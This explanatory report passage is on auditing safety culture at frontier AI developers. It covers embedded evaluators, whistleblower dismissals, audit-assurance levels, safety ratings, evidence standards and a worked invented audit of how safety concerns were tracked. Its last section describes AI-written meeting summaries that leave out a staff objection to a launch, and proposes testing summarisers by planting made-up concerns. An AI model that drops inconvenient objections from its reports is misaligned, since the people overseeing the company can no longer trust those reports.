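One of the three, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI that week for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and wrote, "Nobody had a good answer". After OpenAI announced its four agreements in November, all three researchers said the terms fell short of Altman's promise and made it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

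Anyone can check this criticism against the published terms, but the criticism does not settle whether the three researchers broke a rule. OpenAI has valuable secrets, and a company can reasonably dismiss people who disclose them outside agreed channels, even to someone trustworthy. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what each researcher shared, what the rules were at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar conduct before.

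The dismissals can affect later evidence whoever was right. Suppose ten employees know that their company skipped a safety test, and each has a 30% chance of telling an assessor. The chance that at least one does so is 97%. If the dismissal of a colleague for sharing information makes each person more cautious and the chance falls to 5%, the assessor will hear about the test only 40% of the time:

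chance that somebody tells = 1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

An assessor who starts with a 50% estimate that the company skipped the test should lower it to about 3% after hearing nothing from the less cautious staff, but only to 37% after hearing nothing from the more cautious staff. The calculation assumes no false alarms and treats employees as independent, which they seldom are, so silence may be even weaker evidence that the company ran the test.

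Employees may also change what they write, for example by leaving doubts out of documents an assessor might read. A clear rule can limit this. Anthropic's staff are generally allowed to talk to METR, with stated exceptions, so they can work out in advance whether a conversation is allowed. OpenAI's employees may have to find out whether they are on a list. Even a well-founded dismissal can frighten people who did nothing similar if the company does not explain what conduct it punished.

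### Pledges, laws and bank examiners

Much of this access depends on promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but its one-page text does not specify how the evaluations should work. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four agreements. Critics think these fall short of Altman's promise, but the agreements may well satisfy the accord, because it sets no minimum for access or publication.

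More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for broad access for evaluators, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that limits on access be made public (Reuters). Private interviews would address the main weakness of a list of approved employees, if the company did not also choose who attended.

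State law has moved more slowly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but does not make them hire any. Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the evaluators, but neither became law that year. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 originally proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits.

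Federal action could override state rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though only Congress or the courts can displace them. Congress could do so with a law like the draft Anthropic shared with it. If Congress removed state duties without creating a federal duty to admit auditors, outsiders would depend even more on what companies agree to.

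Anthropic compares its arrangement with the supervision of large banks, where regulators station examiners permanently. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both kinds of outsider can watch decisions over time instead of reading a finished report. But American bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to inspect a bank's affairs, and examiners of national banks can question officers under oath. A bank cannot choose a friendlier examiner or end the arrangement when the findings become uncomfortable.

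METR is better placed than bank examiners to inform the public because it can publish its findings. Regulators normally keep their examination findings confidential, and the bank may not publish them either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve released supervisory records showing that its examiners had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Depositors had not known about those warnings. However, an examiner can privately demand changes, whereas METR cannot force Anthropic to act on its findings.

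California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of an "internal culture" that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to ITPro, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state still has to prove its accusations. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could legally demand messages and testimony that the embedded assessors cannot get. The lawsuit may also make OpenAI more reluctant to attest to what its employees tell Apollo, because the state could use a damaging attestation in court.

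## How a safety-culture audit could use internal records

If California's lawsuit against OpenAI goes ahead, the state's lawyers will search the company's messages for breaches of the law. An auditor could use the same messages to assess how much weight staff give to safety when it requires extra time or money. AI developers already pay outsiders to test their models and certify their security, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that such checks covered how the companies govern themselves.

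### Two proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how far readers can rely on an audit. Auditors mostly take the company's word at the lowest level, while at the highest they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Staff and records open to the auditor | What the auditor could still miss |
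|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, escalation logs, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Safety-related messages, all relevant staff, any decision the auditor picks | Very sophisticated deception |
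| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They call the costs very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An assessment of safety culture across departments appears only at level 3, which they think might be possible from early 2027.

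An auditor of safety culture doesn't have to wait for level 3, which is difficult largely for technical reasons, such as proving that a company has no secret training runs. The auditor mainly needs decision records and interviews, which level 2 already includes, plus a sample of messages.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Some of these organisations would gain work if companies followed the advice, so it is worth getting a second opinion on their estimates of cost and readiness.

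Gomez and colleagues propose a permanent audit office inside the company that reports to the board rather than the managers it examines. It could audit the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or governance (who makes decisions and who can object). Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss what happens in practice. For example, Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had written policies for handling security incidents in 2017, but attackers still exploited a known weakness that it had not fixed.

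The office's staff could be employees, outsiders or both. Employees see more, but the public trusts them less. Gomez and colleagues favour a head of audit who works for the company and can bring in outside specialists. Studying culture is another reason to mix the two, because employees may share the assumptions they are supposed to notice, while outsiders may misunderstand what words mean within the organisation.

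### Ratings based on published documents

Several groups already rate AI companies from outside. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

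xAI scored 50% on the risk culture criterion, partly because its policy mentions employee surveys. However, the policy says only that xAI may survey employees about their "views and projections of important future developments in AI". Such a survey might not reveal whether anyone was afraid to report a failed test.

Stelling and colleagues state that they scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. They give the example of xAI releasing Grok 4 without a model card, although its policy promised to share test results. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

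An auditor can use ratings of companies' safety commitments as a list of promises to check. Anthropic scored 90% for its "speak-up culture", partly because it promises staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety policy. An auditor inside the company could find out how many people had used it and what happened next. Auditors can also learn from changes in wording. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, and its scores fell.

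The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence, including news reports and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Of the nine companies in its summer edition, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The institute used what it could learn about each company's policy to rate it from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and none of the others scored above 1.0.

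Every company scored zero for measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking retaliation or how long investigations take. A zero can simply mean that the institute found no information, so some companies may keep these figures privately. An auditor should ask for them early, since they take little work to produce.

A good policy did not guarantee good treatment. The institute's expert reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

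As evidence of a healthy reporting culture, the institute looks for a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. It also counts a lack of public leaks in a company's favour, reasoning that staff are solving problems internally, though staff may also keep quiet because they are afraid. The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the similarly ambiguous lack of reported retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. The institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture and that it cannot verify what companies tell it.

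### How bank supervisors examine culture

Some bank supervisors look inside the banks they oversee. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) takes its definition of risk culture from one of these supervisors, the European Central Bank. The paper also warns that bad news about risk can fail to reach senior managers.

The Dutch central bank has reviewed behaviour and culture at financial firms since about 2011, using organisational psychologists as well as ordinary examiners. They read documents, survey and interview staff, and sit in on board meetings, where they can see things that minutes leave out, such as a chief executive who speaks first and directors who then agree with him. Directors may behave better when a supervisor is in the room, so the psychologists also need the interviews.

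Australia's financial regulator, APRA, set up an inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank after a series of scandals. In 2018 the inquiry reported that years of financial success had made the bank less attentive to risks that did not show up in its profits. APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital and asked 36 banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against the findings. They described similar weaknesses. Many already knew about the problems, some of which had lasted for years, and they did not understand their own risk cultures well.

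These admissions are weaker evidence than they would have been before the inquiry, because once the regulator had published a list of another bank's faults, a self-assessment that found none would have looked suspicious. The more useful finding was that the problems were old. An auditor of an AI company should likewise record how long the company has known about each problem, because listing a risk is easier than fixing it.

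It is unclear whether bank supervisors' culture reviews prevent failures. Supervisors often review firms they are already worried about and publish little about individual cases, so outsiders cannot easily compare reviewed firms with similar unreviewed ones.

### Which records make good evidence

Financial auditors judge evidence by its relevance, reliability and sufficiency. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim they are testing, reliable if it is hard to falsify and comes from someone with little reason to mislead, and sufficient if there is enough of it to support the conclusion. Auditors generally trust outside records more than the company's own, and what they see for themselves more than what managers tell them.

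A record can be reliable but have little relevance to what an audit is trying to find out. For example, a company's published safety policy is good evidence of what the company promised, but not of whether anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues similarly distinguish organisation charts and policies, which show what a company intends, from interviews and incident records, which can show what people do.

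The ranking below is for the claim that a safety objection can delay a launch, with the best evidence first.

| Record | Relevance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Planned launch dates, dated objections and actual launch dates | High | High, if computers set the dates and nobody can edit them |
| Messages from before anyone expected an audit | High | Good for what people wrote, but they may have decided things aloud |
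| Private interviews with people the auditor chose | High | Depends on memory, and on whether staff trust the auditor |
| Minutes and entries in the official list of concerns | Fairly high | Moderate, because the writers know that managers will read them |
| Staff surveys | Moderate | Moderate, and they measure safety climate |
| Risk reports and system cards | Fairly low | Usually accurate in detail, but the company chose what to include |
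| Published policies | Low | High for promises only |

The order of evidence would change for a different claim. If the auditor wants to know whether staff are afraid to object, interviews come first and launch dates are nearly useless, because staff who are too frightened to object leave no objections to compare with those dates.

The amount of evidence an auditor needs also depends on the claim. One launch that managers delayed because of an objection disproves the claim that objections never matter. To show that objections usually get a fair hearing, an auditor would need to follow many of them.

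### Claims that the records could contradict

An auditor first has to break down the claim "This company has a good safety culture" into smaller claims that could turn out to be false. The broad claim is too vague to test, because almost any record would fit it. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking, for example, whether the company ever released a model despite an unresolved written safety concern, and whether its safety policy ever stopped or changed a decision.

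| Claim | What to examine | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety objection can delay a launch | Every launch to which someone objected in writing | All of them went ahead on time, with serious objections still open |
| The company respects its own safety limits | Test results, limits and release decisions, in order of date | Managers relaxed a limit after seeing a bad result |
| Bad news reaches the board | Teams' original reports and the board's papers | Serious problems are missing or much milder in the board's version |
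| People who object do not suffer for it | Pay, promotions and departures of objectors and similar colleagues | Objectors do worse, and their earlier performance does not explain it |

The auditor should write down the last column before opening any files. Otherwise the company can interpret any result in its own favour, by saying that a delayed launch shows managers listen and a punctual one shows they dealt with the objection quickly. A hostile auditor could just as easily interpret any result against the company. The standard should also allow for mistaken objections, which could easily explain one launch that went ahead over an objection but would be unlikely to explain ten out of ten.

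Next the auditor defines the set of records to examine, for example those for every launch and every message in certain channels between 1 January and 30 June. The auditor should ideally get the total number of records from the computer system before asking anyone for files. If a channel has about 900 messages in most weeks but 40 in the week before a launch, the auditor should find out why.

Auditors should choose some records at random, to see how common something is, and others by following leads, such as an employee's tip or a recent accident, to find rare but serious cases. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs at the highest levels of assurance, but it would be just as useful in a cheaper audit.

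The auditor then traces each concern from the first person who mentioned it to whoever made a decision. They note who heard about it, how the wording changed, what reason the decision-maker gave and whether anyone did the work. Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to find out how a company produces its documents and what incentives the writers face, much as historians do with police reports.

Comparing teams, which may have different habits, helps to interpret the results. So does comparing safety problems with commercial ones. An auditor could follow 50 complaints from big customers in the same way and see which kind of problem the company handles better.

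The auditor, not the company, should choose whom to interview, and should pick some people at random so that managers cannot guess who provided a lead. Questions about events are more useful than questions about attitudes because they are harder to answer with a slogan. For example, the auditor could ask "When did you last see someone delay a launch?" instead of "Does management care about safety?"

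The report should also state what the auditor did not see. Suppose 20 launches drew a written objection and the company withholds the records of four. Managers delayed eight of the other 16. The number delayed among all 20 is between eight and 12, or 40% to 60%, and the auditor can publish that range without guessing why the company withheld the records.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. They cite financial auditing standards in support, but financial auditors are usually milder. When they cannot get enough evidence, they normally qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and they reserve an "adverse" opinion for accounts they have found to be seriously wrong. The milder approach suits a single missing file, but a company's repeated refusal to provide the most important records is itself evidence against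 it.

### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor examines how an AI company handled safety concerns in the six months before a launch. The auditor finds 60 concerns through messages and interviews. Staff are supposed to log each concern and what happened to it in the company's official tracker.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns in messages or interviews | 60 | 100% |
| Also in the official tracker | 24 | 40% |
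| Marked as resolved | 18 | 30% |
| Independent checks support the resolution | 9 | 15% |

The company could truthfully say that it had resolved 75% of these tracked concerns (18 of 24), and a critic could say that the auditor had confirmed a solution for only 15% of all the concerns found, which is also true, but neither figure is a fair summary.

The tracker does not list every safety concern, so any percentage based on it applies only to the concerns recorded there. An entry marked "resolved" is not enough to show that the concern was resolved, since the auditor could confirm only half of those entries.

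The auditor cannot conclude that the company ignored the other 51 concerns, or that managers deliberately kept 36 out of the tracker. The auditor also cannot treat 60 as the total, because some people will have kept their concerns to themselves and the tracker may contain concerns that never came up in the messages. The auditor could estimate the total from the overlap between the sources, with the same assumptions as for hospital incidents.

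The estimate also depends on how the auditor found the concerns. Suppose 40 came from the random sample and 20 from informants' leads, and staff had tracked 20 of those in the sample but only four of those from leads. The best estimate is that staff across the company tracked 50% of the concerns they mentioned, the rate in the random sample. Combining the two groups would lower the figure to 40%, because the informants had pointed to the worst cases.

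The auditor next looks for innocent explanations of the 36 missing concerns.

| What the auditor finds | Number |
|---|---|
| The same concern was in the tracker under another name | 8 |
| An engineer fixed the problem that day, and the code history confirms it | 10 |
| The security team had logged it in its own system | 6 |
| No trace of any decision | 12 |

Removing the eight duplicates leaves 52 concerns. The auditor has now confirmed a solution for 19 (37%), made up of the original nine and the ten quick fixes. For 12 (23%), there is no sign of a decision. That is still a problem, but a much smaller one than it seemed from the first table.

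The nine resolutions also went unconfirmed for different reasons. In four cases the company had deleted the logs under its normal rules, so nobody can tell what happened. In three cases staff did the work after the launch, and in two they never did it. Gomez and colleagues use the same fault as in the first four cases, a company purging data before investigators can examine it, as an example of an audit finding.

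The last five cases are more informative about culture than the missing entries. Staff marked problems "resolved" before fixing them, and then the launch went ahead. Even this could be innocent, because "resolved" might have meant that the team had agreed on a plan. The auditor can check by reading the tracker's instructions and asking several people separately what they thought the word meant.

Auditors can also compare teams. Suppose the research and product teams each raised 30 of the original 60 concerns, and staff tracked 18 of the research team's but only six of the product team's. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance. The product team may have a manager who dislikes bad news, or it may have made most of the quick fixes. Private interviews could help auditors find out which.

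Finally, the auditor follows 50 complaints from major customers over the same six months and finds a decision in all but three cases. That leaves 6% without a decision, compared with 23% of the safety concerns, which suggests that the company takes more care over commercial problems. This may be partly because customers telephone when nobody answers them, while an engineer with a vague worry may let it drop. But a company that gave safety a high priority could appoint someone to follow up those worries.

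A fair report would state that the company left no record of a decision on 12 of the 52 safety concerns the auditor found, marked five as resolved before finishing the work, and lost track of commercial problems less often. It would not call the culture "poor", because nobody knows how many concerns a well-run AI company loses track of. Similar audits of several companies would provide a comparison, and a second audit of the same company would at least show whether it was improving.

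### Ways an audit could go wrong

Staff who know an audit is coming can write records to impress the auditor. Suppose the company announces its next audit in March, and the share of concerns logged in the tracker rises from 40% to 90%. The rise could reflect a real improvement or just an effort to look good. If independent checks still support only half of the recorded resolutions, record-keeping has improved more than the handling of concerns. Logging concerns for appearance's sake can still do some good, because someone may read them.

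The auditor can make the audit harder to game by using records from before the announcement, keeping the sample secret, and relying on records people need for other purposes, such as code histories and computing bills. A company can also game the audit by picking an auditor that depends on it for future work. To reduce this dependence, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for level 3 audits.

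Legal privilege protects confidential communication with lawyers, so it can keep important discussions from the auditor. The company can still provide a list of the withheld messages, with dates, participants and general subjects, as parties to American lawsuits commonly do. If the share of safety-test messages withheld as privileged rises from 5% to 30% when the audit begins, the auditor should report the change, though there may be a good reason for it, such as a new lawsuit. Copying a lawyer into a message does not automatically make it privileged, so an independent lawyer could check a sample of the company's privilege claims.

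Decisions have visible effects even if people stop writing things down. If a launch date moves, or a critic of the launch changes jobs, and nobody has recorded why, the auditor can ask each person involved for an account before they have time to compare versions. A company could reasonably object that people often settle things quickly by talking, so the auditor should check whether important safety decisions lack a written reason more often than important commercial ones do.

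Employees may see the audit as surveillance, with good reason if managers receive the results. The auditor can limit the search to work channels where people discuss safety, keep the copies outside the company's control, and report nothing about identifiable individuals except in cases of serious wrongdoing. The audit agreement should also bar the company from reusing the auditor's search tools on its staff.

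Small samples leave a lot of doubt. If the 18 resolved concerns were a random sample from a much longer list, and checks supported nine of the resolutions, the true share of sound resolutions across the list could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 74%. That is enough to reject a claim that staff had properly resolved 95% of the concerns, but not enough to say whether they had properly resolved most of them. An auditor with limited time should test two or three claims thoroughly rather than 20 superficially.

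Fast growth can make a finding out of date. Brundage and colleagues class safety culture among the slow-moving parts of a company and suggest examining it once or twice a year, which may be too seldom for an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. When a company doubles in a year, at least half its staff joined within that year, and an audit of older messages largely describes people who are now a minority. The auditor should date every finding and repeat a small part of the audit after a major reorganisation. If new staff in new teams handle concerns as their predecessors did, the habit probably belongs to the company and not to a few individuals.

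The newest difficulty is that AI systems can now write many of the records. Suppose nine people at a meeting support a launch and one says that the tests were inadequate. An AI-written summary might read "the team discussed testing and agreed to proceed". A human secretary who wrote the same sentence would have chosen to leave the objection out. An AI summary may omit it only because of how the program usually summarises meetings, so the omission is weaker evidence about the people who were there.

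The auditor can compare a sample of summaries with recordings and ask for the instructions that staff gave the program that wrote them. If a manager told it to "keep this positive", or deleted an objection from its draft, that choice is evidence about the manager. This would work only if companies kept the drafts and instructions.

The auditor could also use AI summaries of material too sensitive for a company to share directly, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This would protect secrets and employees' privacy, but it adds another step at which bad news can be left out. Before relying on such a summary, the auditor could hide 20 made-up safety concerns among the messages and count how many the AI reports. If it reports only 12, a concern's absence from the summary is weak evidence that nobody raised it.
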